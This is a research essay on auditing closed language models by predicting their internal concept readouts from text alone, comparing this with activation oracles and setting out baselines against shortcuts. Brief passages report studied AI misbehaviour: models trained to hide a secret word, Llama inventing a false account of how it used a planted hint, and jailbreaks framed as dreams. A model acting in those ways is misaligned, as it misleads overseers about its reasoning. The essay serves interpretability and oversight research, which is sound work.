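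The language of the text used to fit a lens can cause a subtler mismatch. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) reports that lenses fitted on English and on Chinese text can produce words in different languages from the same activation. If one source model's lens was fitted on English Wikipedia and another's on Chinese web pages, the labels would differ even where the models' concepts matched. The developer should fit every lens on the same text and merge translations into one concept. However, merging can combine different meanings, since a single entry for "bug" covers both the insect and the software fault.

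### Training the predictor

With the labels ready, the developer can train a classifier or fine-tune a language model to write the list. A classifier reads the question and answer and gives each concept $c$ a probability $p_c$. If $r_c$ is 1 when the concept is on the label list and 0 otherwise, the usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{c}\Big[r_c\log p_c + (1-r_c)\log(1-p_c)\Big]$$

With the template lens's list, a typical label would have five ones and 13,726 zeros. A classifier can get a low loss by giving every concept a probability near zero, so the developer has to weight the ones more heavily.

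When source models disagree, the loss trains the predictor to estimate how often a concept appears in their readouts for a given text. If the same question and answer appear in many traces, and "spider" is in three quarters of their readouts, the loss is lowest at $p_c = 0.75$. If most of the traces come from one model, the estimate mostly reflects that model's readouts.

A language model that writes the list can name any concept, including ones outside a fixed vocabulary. It usually learns by predicting each token of the correct list, which penalises it for giving the right concepts in a different order. It also needs a way to rank its guesses. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to measure the confidence of models that read activations to find a secret word. Scoring each word on a list of candidates gave the highest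 accuracy and the most informative confidence on all four models they tested. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal. Without a candidate list, the best measure was how often twenty sampled answers agreed.

This suggests combining the two designs by fine-tuning a language model to score each concept on a fixed list. The evidence is indirect because a readout has several right answers, unlike the secret-word task, which has one.

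Training should take a modest amount of compute. Karvonen and colleagues trained on about a million examples, which took 10 hours on one high-end processor for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 hours for one with 70 billion. They trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. A predictor of similar size that takes text as input would probably need about as much compute.

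### Scoring the predictions

Two standard measures compare the predicted list with the readout. Let $L$ be the set of concepts in the label and $T_k$ the predictor's top $k$ guesses. Then

$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{|T_k \cap L|}{k}, \qquad \text{recall at } k = \frac{|T_k \cap L|}{|L|}$$

Precision at $k$ is the share of the predictor's top $k$ guesses that are in the label, and recall at $k$ is the share of the label that those guesses cover. In the spider example, the label is "spider", "arachnid", "insect", "crawl" and "count". Suppose the predictor's top five guesses are "spider", "insect", "tarantula", "octopus" and "number". Two of them are in the label, so precision at 5 and recall at 5 are both 2/5 = 0.4. The two scores are equal because both lists have five entries. If the next five guesses included one more word from the label, precision at 10 would be 0.3 and recall at 10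 would be 0.6.

The number of concepts in the label limits both scores. If filtering leaves only two, precision at 5 cannot exceed 0.4 even for a perfect predictor. If it leaves none, recall is undefined, and the developer has to report separately how often the predictor correctly returns no concepts.

A score of 0.4 is far above the expected precision of about 0.0004 for five random picks from 13,731 concepts, but random guessing is a weak comparison. If the developer had used the nine filler words from the GPT-2 lens as labels, a predictor that always listed those nine words would have a recall at 9 of 1.0 without using the question. Its precision at 9 would be only 0.11, which is one reason to report both metrics. An answer-only baseline is one better comparison.

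If the correct concept is "spider", exact matching gives no credit for "tarantula", although it's a better guess than "octopus". *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) notes that models trained to describe activations may produce a close associate of the right word but never the word itself. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a language model graded each answer as directly relevant, related or unrelated. Such a grader would give credit for "tarantula", but it might also accept "web" or "animal", which show only that the predictor identified the topic. Results should therefore include exact-match scores alongside any graded ones.

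### Applying it to a closed model

In the last step, the auditor gives the predictor a question and the closed model's answer, and reads off the top concepts. The question may be only part of the closed model's input, because companies often put hidden instructions in front of it. The source models' traces would contain their instructions in full, so a predictor trained only on complete traces will treat the visible part of a closed model's input as the whole. The developer can prepare the predictor for this by hiding the instructions in some of the training traces, although this makes those labels harder to predict.

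No published result shows how well a concept predictor trained on one model works on another, but there is evidence from related tasks. *Sightline* (2026) studies data flow in applications that call language models, roughly which parts of a call's input its output draws on. It treated each of four open models in turn as closed and had the other three read that model's recorded calls, each using only settings fitted on its own outputs. Across the twelve pairs, accuracy was between 4.2 points lower and 3.2 points higher than when a model read its own calls. Giving one reading model labels from the "closed" model did not improve its accuracy.

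This is in effect a surrogate baseline, because the reader processes the other model's text and uses its own internals. Reading through Qwen3-8B beat simple word matching by 14.3 to 15.5 points, so the readers used more than shared words. Still, the text usually contains much more information about which passage an answer draws on than about an unstated concept.

The other piece of evidence comes from *jspace lenses*, in which a developer called solarkyle released lenses for four Gemma models and one Qwen model, with records of each answering 500 trivia questions. The collection includes a small classifier that estimates whether an answer is wrong from ten features of the lens readouts. After training on one Gemma model, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.74 to 0.78 on the others, so it rated a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one about three times in four.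 However, this worked only after rescaling the features separately for each model, and computing them requires reading the new model's activations.

### Methods that learn to read activations

Four published methods train a language model to describe another model's internal state, much as the predictor would, but they give it the other model's activations. The oldest design is the meta-model. In *Meta-Models* (2024), Costarelli, Allen and colleagues trained phi-2, a small Microsoft model, to read the activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

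| Method | What the reader receives | What it learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-models (Costarelli and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B activations, passed to phi-2 | Yes-or-no answers about sentiment, emotion and language |
| LatentQA (Pan and colleagues) | Activations from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B | Answers to 16,732 questions about an instruction the model received |
| Activation Oracles (Karvonen and colleagues) | Activations from three depths of the reader's own base model | About a million answers on system prompts, text categories and neighbouring words |
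| Predictive Concept Decoders (Huang and colleagues) | 16 concepts per token, which an encoder selects from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B | The next words of web text, then answers about what the model assumes of its user |
| Text-only predictor (a design) | Question and answer | The concept list from a lens |

Costarelli and colleagues tested whether their reader could detect lying, which was not among its training tasks. A version trained only on sentiment scored 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5, and an untrained version scored about 0.2. Training on sentiment, emotion and language together gave only about 0.5, so adding tasks did not always help. They claim generalisation across model families, by which they mean that a reader from one family can learn to interpret activations from another. They repeated the experiment with a second model, InternLM, but did not test a trained reader on a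 model it was not trained on.

The other methods have not been tested on unrelated models either. Pan and colleagues and Huang and colleagues build the reader from a copy of the model under study. Each Activation Oracle reads activations only from its own base model and fine-tuned versions of it. Activations are hard to transfer because their length and the meaning of each direction differ between models. Text has the same form for every model, so a text-only predictor can at least accept input from a closed model.

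### What is lost without activations

How much a predictor loses by seeing only text instead of activations depends on the experiment. Pan and colleagues gave their decoder the activations for a phrase such as "LeBron James" and asked what sport he plays. It did better than earlier methods, with 90.4% accuracy on sports, but a language model could answer "basketball" from the name alone. Activation readers can succeed at such tasks without interpreting anything, by recovering the input text from the activations and answering from that. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list this problem, called text inversion, among those that make activation readers hard to evaluate. A text-only predictor already has the text that inversion recovers.

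Pan and colleagues' test with hidden personas gives a better measure of what a text reader loses. They told a model to pretend to be a famous person and recorded a conversation that did not include the instruction. Their decoder saw only activations from the user's messages, while GPT-4 read the whole conversation. The decoder beat GPT-4 by only 2.7 points when the 25 candidates came from different walks of life, but by 18.7 points when all 25 were scientists. In one example, the model's replies hinted at codebreaking, which fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, and the decoder identified the right one from the activations. GPT-4 had no training on this task, so the gap may overstate how far a trained text reader would fall behind the decoder.

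Huang and colleagues' experiments also include cases where the text contains the answer. In one, they asked Llama for a large prime number and included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". The decoder often revealed that Llama had used the hint, while Llama tended to invent a clever method when asked how it found the number. A predictor that read the question would also see the hint. In another experiment, users tricked the model into giving dangerous instructions by framing them as a dream. The decoder recognised the harmful request 50% of the time, and every other method stayed below 30%. But the researchers had used GPT-5-mini to identify the successful tricks from the replies, so a capable reader could recognise the harm from the text.

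Text is much less useful when the information is in the model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies, which might say that Maria Silva's favourite food is pizza. The test prompt gave only the person's name. Activation Oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. A text-only predictor trained on other models' traces has never encountered Maria Silva and could only guess a popular food. In another test, the models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracles found the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. A text-only predictor would have some chance here because the hints are text. Methods that only prompt the model beat the oracles on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

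A predictor that receives only text cannot detect a change in the model's internal state that leaves the text unchanged. Huang and colleagues gave Llama the message "Hi." and added a vector for one of 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, to its activations. Their decoder named the right concept much more often than Llama did when asked. A similar experiment in the LessWrong post *models are blind outside the j space nlas aren t* used one neutral passage with and without an added concept. A natural language autoencoder named the concept 46% of the time when it was present and never when it was absent. A text-only predictor would receive the same passage in both cases, so it could tell them apart only if the added concept changed what the model wrote next.

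## How much can the text reveal about what happened inside the model?

Two models can produce the same transcript from different internal states, and a text-only predictor will give the same answer for both. The accuracy it loses depends on how often models that write the same text differ internally, and information theory gives the exact relation.

### The limit in principle

Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the output, $C$ the readout and $M$ the model. We treat $M$ as a random draw from some population of models because the predictor has no access to $M$'s inner workings.

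Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fact that is already known has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy $H(C\mid X,Y)$ is the average uncertainty about the readout that remains for someone who has read the input and the output:

$$H(C\mid X,Y) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\sum_{c} p(c\mid x,y)\,\log_2 p(c\mid x,y)$$

The conditional mutual information $I(C;M\mid X,Y)$ is the amount by which that uncertainty would fall if the reader also learned which model wrote the text:

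$$I(C;M\mid X,Y) = H(C\mid X,Y) - H(C\mid X,Y,M)$$

The last term is the uncertainty left for someone who knows both the text and the model, and it is zero. A model's activations are a fixed function of its weights and the tokens it processes. Chance enters only when the model samples its next word, and by the time $Y$ is written down, that has already happened. Anyone with the weights can rerun the transcript and get the same activations, apart from small rounding differences between machines, and a lens is a fixed calculation on those activations. So

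$$H(C\mid X,Y) = I(C;M\mid X,Y)$$

Once the text is known, the only remaining uncertainty is about which model wrote it. If every model that answers "eight" to the spider question had the same readout, a good enough predictor would always be right on that question. Where the readouts differ, no predictor can be right about every model unless it can tell from the text which model wrote it. A larger predictor or more training traces can reduce the error, but cannot remove the part caused by these differences.

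The derivation assumes that $X$ is the whole input. If a company puts hidden instructions in front of the visible question, $H(C\mid X,Y,M)$ is no longer zero, and the predictor loses that much information as well. The same happens if someone adds a vector to the activations during the run.

An auditor nearly always knows the name of the closed model $M$, but the name removes the uncertainty about $M$ only if the predictor has learned from that model's traces. Without them, the name gives the predictor no useful information.

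Finally, each model has its own fitted lens, so differences between lenses count as differences between models. Some of $I(C;M\mid X,Y)$ is therefore labelling noise, and missing it does not make a predictor less useful to an auditor.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 models all answer "eight" to the spider question. In 70 of them, "spider" appears in the middle layers. The other 30 have memorised a link from "webs" and "legs" to "eight" and have no intermediate concept. These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real split. An auditor has one transcript, which is equally likely to come from any of the 100.

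The best text-only predictor always says "spider" and is right 70% of the time. Guessing "spider" at random in 70% of cases would be worse, since it would be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is

$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 \approx 0.88 \text{ bits}$$

which is close to that of a coin flip.

The predictor is wrong about all 30 memorisers and no other models. An auditor would most like to find the memorisers, because they reached an ordinary answer by an unusual route. Reporting a probability instead of a word is more honest but doesn't help to find them, since the predictor would report 0.7 for all 100 models.

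The 70% accuracy also depends on the mix of models. If the developer trained the predictor on models like these, but 70 of every 100 closed models were memorisers, the predictor would be right only 30% of the time. A predictor that knew the true split would still be right 70% of the time, by always answering that there is no intermediate concept.

### Privileged information

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines privileged information as information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not through black-box access such as prompting. The memorisers' route would be privileged if no question could reveal it, which is a stricter condition than being missing from one transcript.

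They wanted to know whether tools that describe activations in words convey any privileged information. They tested Pan and colleagues' LatentQA decoder and Patchscopes, an older method that copies an activation into a separate run of a language model and lets that run continue in words. They used a benchmark that developers of both methods had used, which covers six kinds of fact. For example, the input mentions a country and the question asks for its currency. Other questions ask for an athlete's sport or a product's company.

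The important control gave an ordinary copy of the same model the input text and the question, but no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, the control and the decoder both averaged 0.64, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral-8B, the control scored 0.68, the decoder 0.61, and Patchscopes 0.27. On Llama, the decoder beat the control at naming an athlete's sport (0.84 to 0.76) but lost at naming the country a food comes from (0.45 to 0.58).

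To investigate why the decoder succeeded, Li and colleagues then trained a model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and passed the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama. With that text, Llama also averages 0.64 across the six tasks. Reconstructing the input text could therefore explain the decoder's score.

This result was discouraging for people who build activation readers but encouraging for text-only prediction, since it means that text is enough for this kind of question. However, most models agree on these facts, so the answer hardly depends on which closed model $M$ is, and a predictor that does well on them is reporting common knowledge.

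To find a case where the answer does depend on the model, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, the test with invented biographies that Karvonen and colleagues later adapted. Only the fine-tuned target model knows the six facts about each person, such as country and favourite food, and its prompt is just "My name is" and a name. One version of the data follows social stereotypes about names, another shuffles the attributes, and a third uses fantasy names and attributes, such as Thexyx Wyryx from the country of Lumina. These are the scores for country of origin with Llama:

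| Version | Text only | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes follow stereotypes | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Attributes shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Fantasy names and attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The target model completed sentences about where fantasy characters come from with an accuracy of 0.86, so it had learned the facts. But on the fantasy version, both methods of reading activations scored zero on all six attributes.

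Li and colleagues rescored the decoder's answers for the shuffled version against the stereotyped countries, which the shuffled model had never learned, and accuracy rose from 0.03 to 0.94. This suggests that the decoder was inferring the country from the person's name. They also ran the reverse experiment, with a decoder that had learned the fantasy facts and a target that hadn't. A decoder that faithfully read the target should have found none of these facts, but this one scored between 0.12 and 0.45, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing would explain some of that accuracy, but probably not the higher scores.

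Like the text-only control, a text-only predictor would score zero on the fantasy version, however well it was trained. The activation readers also scored zero, but it is less clear that they face the same kind of limit, because nothing in "My name is Thexyx Wyryx" requires the model to recall a favourite food, and it may not have done so. In a related experiment, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier directly on the activations, and it reached only 0.18 to 0.38. A concept the model uses to work out its answer should leave a stronger trace than a fact it has no reason to retrieve. The experiments cover only models with about 8 billion parameters.

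### The same text with different internal states

The natural reply to Li and colleagues is to keep the text fixed, change the model's internals, and see whether the readout changes.

Karvonen and colleagues found some signal when they rebuilt the shuffled version of PersonaQA. Their oracles scored 14% on open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader. The researchers suspect the facts were hard to find in the activations at all. The fine-tuned models correctly answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the invented people, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

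*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides much clearer evidence. It used three fine-tuned copies of each of four open models. Each copy had learned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. The three copies of a model received the same prompts, which asked for the secret and contained none of these words, so they processed identical text up to the start of the reply. A natural language autoencoder trained on the original model then described each copy's activations. It named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of the prompt positions, and a different copy's word at 2.8% at most. Text inversion can't explain this difference, because the text was the same for all three copies.

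Here $X$ is constant and $C$ changes with $M$, so a text-only predictor must fail. Even if it knew the three candidate words, it could pick the right one from the prompt at best one time in three, leaving $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of uncertainty. Seeing the reply would reduce this uncertainty somewhat, because the copies' replies contain hints. However, these models were deliberately trained to differ in one hidden respect, and ordinary models may differ less or in less convenient ways.

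In injection experiments, such as the neutral-passage test of an autoencoder, the same model processes the same words with and without an added concept, so even the weights don't differ.

A concept injected weakly into a model's activations can go unnoticed in what the model writes. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test with a faint "pirate" vector. The oracle, which reads activations, detected the vector before the writing had changed, while a language model that read the output did not detect it.

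The rest of that report is less favourable to activation readers. In one test, the researchers gave Qwen 3 32B pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. At 54 points in the model's working, they spliced in identical neutral phrases so that only the model's state differed. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. A predictor with the whole transcript has an advantage here because it can read the problem and see that a fact is missing.

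The same researchers roughly measured how much a text reader can recover. They collected 2,300 points at which Qwen changed course in its reasoning, choosing ones where the reason wasn't obvious from the preceding text, and asked the oracle why. About 230 of its answers were correct and specific. For about 130 of these, a little over half, a language model given only the preceding text could also answer correctly, even though the cases were picked to be difficult for a text reader. This figure relies on language models' judgement and leaves out everything the oracle missed.

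The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, attributes many apparent successes to text inversion. Bauer and colleagues have since included a test in their benchmark that checks whether an oracle uses more than the surface tokens.

### What could narrow the gap without the weights

An auditor who can still query the closed model can collect further evidence, $Z$. By the same definitions,

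$$H(C\mid X,Y,Z) = H(C\mid X,Y) - I(C;Z\mid X,Y)$$

The evidence helps to the extent that it distinguishes models with different readouts. Evidence that only distinguishes between models that share the readout "spider" doesn't help, even if it identifies the model's developer.

Token probabilities are the easiest kind to get. In the example of the 100 models, suppose the interface also gives the probability of "eight", which is above 0.9 for 60 of the 70 "spider" models and only 6 of the 30 memorisers (again, invented numbers). A predictor that predicts "spider" for the 66 models with a high probability and "no concept" for the other 34 is right about 60 of the first group and 24 of the second, or 84 models in total. It could not have identified those 24 memorisers before. The uncertainty falls from 0.88 bits to about 0.59.

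This works only if the predictor's training traces included the probabilities, and if confidence correlates with route in the closed model as it did in the source models. No one seems to have tested the second condition.

When the interface returns no probabilities, an auditor can ask the same question many times and count the answers. Fifty repetitions are usually enough to distinguish a model that answers "eight" 95% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time. But if a memoriser answers "six" once in a thousand attempts, a hundred samples will miss that answer about 90% of the time. Repetition doesn't help at temperature zero, where a model always gives its most probable next word.

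Asking different questions can reveal more than repeating one. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, study how many questions it takes to sort models into two equally common classes by their responses alone. They break the differences between models down into $r$ directions. For each direction $\ell$, $\rho_\ell$ is the probability that a randomly chosen question carries no information about it. With $m$ questions and $n$ models whose class is already known, the probability that even the best classifier does no better than chance is at most

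$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{r}\rho_\ell^{\,m} + \gamma(n)$$

where $\gamma(n)$ shrinks to zero as the number of known models grows. The first part falls exponentially with the number of questions. Suppose there is one direction and we want the total to be at most 0.1, with half of that allowed for each part. If half of all questions are uninformative, 5 questions are enough. If 90% are, it takes 29.

Helm and colleagues tested this on 100 fine-tuned copies of a small Qwen model, half of them trained on questions about politics and government. Questions about politics separated the two groups best at every number of questions they tried. Questions on unrelated topics did worse but still beat chance, so even a badly chosen question carries some information about the model.

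For a concept predictor, the second part of the bound is harder. The known models are the source models, of which there may be only a few dozen. Helm and colleagues had 100 copies of one model that differed only in their fine-tuning, whereas a closed model may be unlike every source model. Helm and colleagues also note that, without assumptions about the two classes, $\gamma(n)$ can stay large for any given number of models.

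A question about something else shows what kind of model it is, but it doesn't directly probe the run that the auditor cares about. To stay closer to that run, the auditor can give the closed model the same transcript again and add a different question at the end each time. Attention carries information only forwards, so the activations over the transcript are the same whichever question follows. A concept that had no effect on the original answer may affect one of the new ones. This could matter in cases like Anthropic's Spanish passage, where swapping "Spanish" for "French" inside the model didn't change how it continued the text but did change which author it named.

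All of these methods share a limit. Helm and colleagues formalise a black-box model as its distribution of responses to every possible input, so two models with the same distributions are the same model. If a memoriser and a "spider" model gave every answer with the same probability, we could not tell them apart with any number of questions.

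## Does the predictor follow the reasoning, or guess from the answer?

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the country where the footballer Zinedine Zidane was born. The model answers "Paris", and the unstated intermediate concept is "France". A predictor can output "France" after reading only the word "Paris", because the two words often occur together. That prediction would be right if the model had first identified Zidane's country, but the predictor would give the same output if the model had only memorised a link between Zidane and Paris.

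Training does not discourage guessing from the answer. The loss falls whenever the predictor's list matches the readout, however the predictor produced it. If "Paris" is enough to get "France" right on most training traces, using the question as well would lower the loss only a little.

At least four shortcuts can raise a predictor's score, and each needs its own test.

| Shortcut | Example | Test |
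|---|---|---|
| Answer to concept | "Paris" goes with "France" | Answer-only baseline: train the same predictor without the question |
| Question to concept | "Spins webs" goes with "spider" | Input-only baseline: train the same predictor without the answer |
| Topic to concept | Any question about animals' legs goes with "insect" | Shuffled pairs: score each prediction against the readout for another question on the same topic |
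| Frequent concepts | A few words appear in nearly every readout | Fixed list: output the commonest concepts for every item |

### Guessing from the answer

Natural language processing researchers ran into the first of these problems in 2018. In language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers had written the hypotheses for the main datasets. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, the "neither" hypothesis was that she sells them to provide for her family. Inventing a motive is an easy way to write a "neither" hypothesis, so a classifier can learn to treat motives as a sign of that label.

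In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues tested for such patterns by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled far more of them correctly than a system that always chose the most common label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak and colleagues ran the same check on ten datasets and argued that every report on such a dataset should include it. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), the hypothesis-only system beat always choosing the most common label on six of the ten.

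The problem remains when a language model replaces the crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on data that language models wrote. Classifiers trained on one model's data did much better on other models' data than on human-written data, perhaps because the models write in similar ways. A developer who has a language model write the prompts for a concept predictor should expect similar patterns in the questions.

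An answer-only baseline tests whether a concept predictor follows the reasoning or guesses from the answer. The baseline needs the same architecture, training traces and compute as the predictor, because otherwise the gap between them partly reflects differences in size or training.

### What a score of 72% can hide

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer tests a predictor on 100 questions and measures precision at 1, the share of questions where the predictor's top guess is in the readout. The answer gives the concept away in 70 of the questions, as "Paris" does, but not in the other 30.

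| | Answer gives the concept away (70 items) | Answer does not (30 items) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 66 (94%) | 6 (20%) | 72% |
| Answer-only baseline | 65 (93%) | 5 (17%) | 70% |

The predictor is right on 72% of the items, and the baseline is right on 70% without reading any of the questions, so reading them gained the predictor two items out of 100. On the 30 items where the answer doesn't help identify the intermediate concept, the predictor is wrong four times out of five. An auditor would need the predictor most for those items, since on the others she can infer the concept from the answer herself, as in getting from "Paris" to "France".

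The overall score also depends on how many easy items the test contains. If its success rate in each group stayed the same, the predictor would score 87% on a test with 90 easy items and 42% on a test with 30.

The one-question lead on the hard questions is too small to interpret, because six correct out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 37%. To detect a difference between 20% and 17% four times out of five, the developer would need about 2,100 hard questions for each system, or fewer if both systems answered the same ones.

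When both systems answer the same items, only the items that exactly one of them gets right help show which is better. The two-item lead could mean that the predictor won 2 such items and lost none, or that it won 12 and lost 10. McNemar's test, which Li and colleagues used to compare activation readers with their text-only control, uses only these disagreements. Even a split of 2 to 0 is weak evidence, because two equally accurate systems would split two disagreements that unevenly half the time.

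The developer should therefore report the two groups separately, put the baseline's score next to the predictor's in each, and give the number of disagreements in each direction.

Sorting items into easy and hard by whether the baseline gets them right would give the baseline 100% on the easy group and zero on the hard group by construction, so any predictor would look impressive on the hard group. One alternative is to call an answer easy if its most common concept appears in the readout in more than some share, such as 80%, of the training traces with that answer. This method can't classify answers that are missing from the traces, though a language model may still be able to guess the concepts that go with them. For those answers, the developer can train a second answer-only predictor on different traces and use it only for sorting.

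### Guessing from the question

Beating the answer-only baseline by a wide margin would show that the predictor uses the question, but not that it has learned anything about the model under study, because the question is the same for any model.

Information about a particular model can reach the predictor only through the answer. With the entropies defined earlier, the most that the answer can add is

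$$I(C;Y\mid X) = H(C\mid X) - H(C\mid X,Y)$$

If the developer scores the predictor and both baselines by average log loss, and all three are close to the best possible, the predictor's gain over the input-only baseline estimates $I(C;Y\mid X)$, the information the answer adds about the concept once the question is known. Its gain over the answer-only baseline estimates $I(C;X\mid Y)$, the information the question adds once the answer is known.

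For an auditor, the gain over the input-only baseline is the more important of the two. If an input-only baseline also scored 72% in the invented example, the answers would have added nothing, and the developer could have predicted equally well without querying the closed model. Li and colleagues' control, which tied with the activation reader on Llama, was an input-only system.

### Topics and common words

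A predictor can learn to output "insect", "animal" and "crawl" for every question about animals' legs. Those words will match part of the readout for both the spider question and a question about the animal that makes honey. Both baselines can learn to do the same, so comparing the predictor with them may not reveal this.

The test is to score each prediction against the readout for a different question on the same topic. If precision at 5 is 0.40 for the true pairs and 0.35 for these shuffled pairs, only 0.05 of the score is specific to the question. Shuffling across the whole test set would make the test too easy to pass, because a prediction about legs will rarely match a readout about tax law.

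*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. These probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by working out an activation's position. To test for this, the paper compares each probe with a control trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average AUC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. A concept predictor would have to beat a control trained on labels shuffled among examples on the same topic.

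Another check is to remove words from the question. In *LEX-EC*, Harbison and Goel (2026) studied language models that guess people's personality traits from their writing. They masked topical and demographic words but kept function words and words about emotion and thinking. In introductions that students wrote for an online course, the models' guesses about extraversion tracked the students' questionnaire results, but less well after masking, which suggests that some of the signal came from what the students wrote about. For the spider question, a developer could mask only "webs". If the prediction is still "spider" with the same confidence, the predictor is relying on something other than that clue.

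Frequent concepts are a problem because they may appear in the labels even when they are irrelevant. Anthropic's template lens, which covers whole words and phrases, ranked a small set of words near the top of its readouts for a large share of transcripts where they were irrelevant. Filtering them out worked well, although *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes this as not a principled solution. The tuned lens has a related flaw. In Sonnet 4.5's early layers, nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens at predicting the next word comes from its bias, a constant $b_\ell$ that it adds regardless of the activation.

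The attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 shows how easily a constant list of words can score best. The experimenter measured how highly each lens ranked GPT-2's own top word on 60 prompts that were not used to fit the lens. The Jacobian lens began to score best only after the experimenter deleted all but the largest 1% of the values in its matrices, and its top words were then the same few commas, spaces and other filler for every prompt. Commas and spaces are often the next token in ordinary text, so a lens that always ranks them highly scores well without using the activation.

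He also found a correlation of 0.656 between a token's frequency and the constant that both lenses add to its score. Removing that constant made both lenses much worse. In the earliest layer, the logit lens's typical rank for the correct word worsened from 43 to 910, and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The order of the two lenses didn't change, but their absolute ranks had depended heavily on word frequency. He discovered the false win only by reading the words that the lens produced.

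The developer of a concept predictor should find the most common concepts in the training readouts, output those same concepts for every test item, and report the score. They must do this after applying any filter for generic words, because "animal" will still be near the top of the list if many of the traces contain questions about animals.

Chance-corrected agreement is a second safeguard. Harbison and Goel use Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed rate of agreement $p_o$ with the rate $p_e$ expected by chance:

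$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If "answer" appears in 90 of 100 readouts, a predictor that always lists it agrees with the label 90% of the time. Chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is zero.

### What control tasks can and cannot catch

Hewitt and Liang introduced a more general check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A probe that labels words as nouns or verbs may succeed because the activations encode grammar. It may also succeed by memorising which words are verbs. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the control in two steps. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might become a preposition, and then relabels the whole dataset accordingly. Nothing about grammar helps with the new labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising. The difference between the two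 scores is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

A developer could do the same with answers by training the predictor on arbitrary pairs, such as "Paris" with "violin" and "eight" with "harbour". If it learns them well, it can memorise which concept goes with which answer, so its score on answers that recur in training is weak evidence that it follows the reasoning.

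A good result on this control would be less reassuring. A predictor built from a language model can already link Paris to France. That link doesn't help it learn "violin", so the predictor could have high selectivity and still be guessing every concept from the answer. Only the answer-only baseline would detect this.

Selectivity can mislead in the other direction too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. The probe's accuracy on random labels was 74.48%, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other experiments showed the opposite. The researchers attributed this to the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe, not from the representations it reads. A fine-tuned language model is closer to their prompted probe than to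 a small classifier, so its selectivity score will be hard to interpret.

### Two-step questions without shortcuts

Language models can take shortcuts too, and researchers have built datasets to prevent this. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the unstated step is Stevie Wonder. For some types of question, they found strong evidence of two-step recall, in more than 80% of the prompts. On average, they found only moderate evidence for the second step. They did not rule out that a model had seen the first and last names in a question together, such as "Superstition" and the name of Wonder's mother.

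In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to exclude cases where a model can guess the answer without the intermediate step. One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intermediate is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could skip 1984 because Johansson and the United States often appear in the same text, or because "United States" is a good guess after the words "the country of".

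For the first shortcut, they searched about 4.8 billion documents and dropped every question whose subject and answer appeared together in any of them. For the second, they removed the subject from the question, leaving "the year the person was born", and excluded the question for any model that still answered correctly. They also excluded runs in which the model wrote down the intermediate concept. The resulting dataset, SOCRATES, has 7,232 questions.

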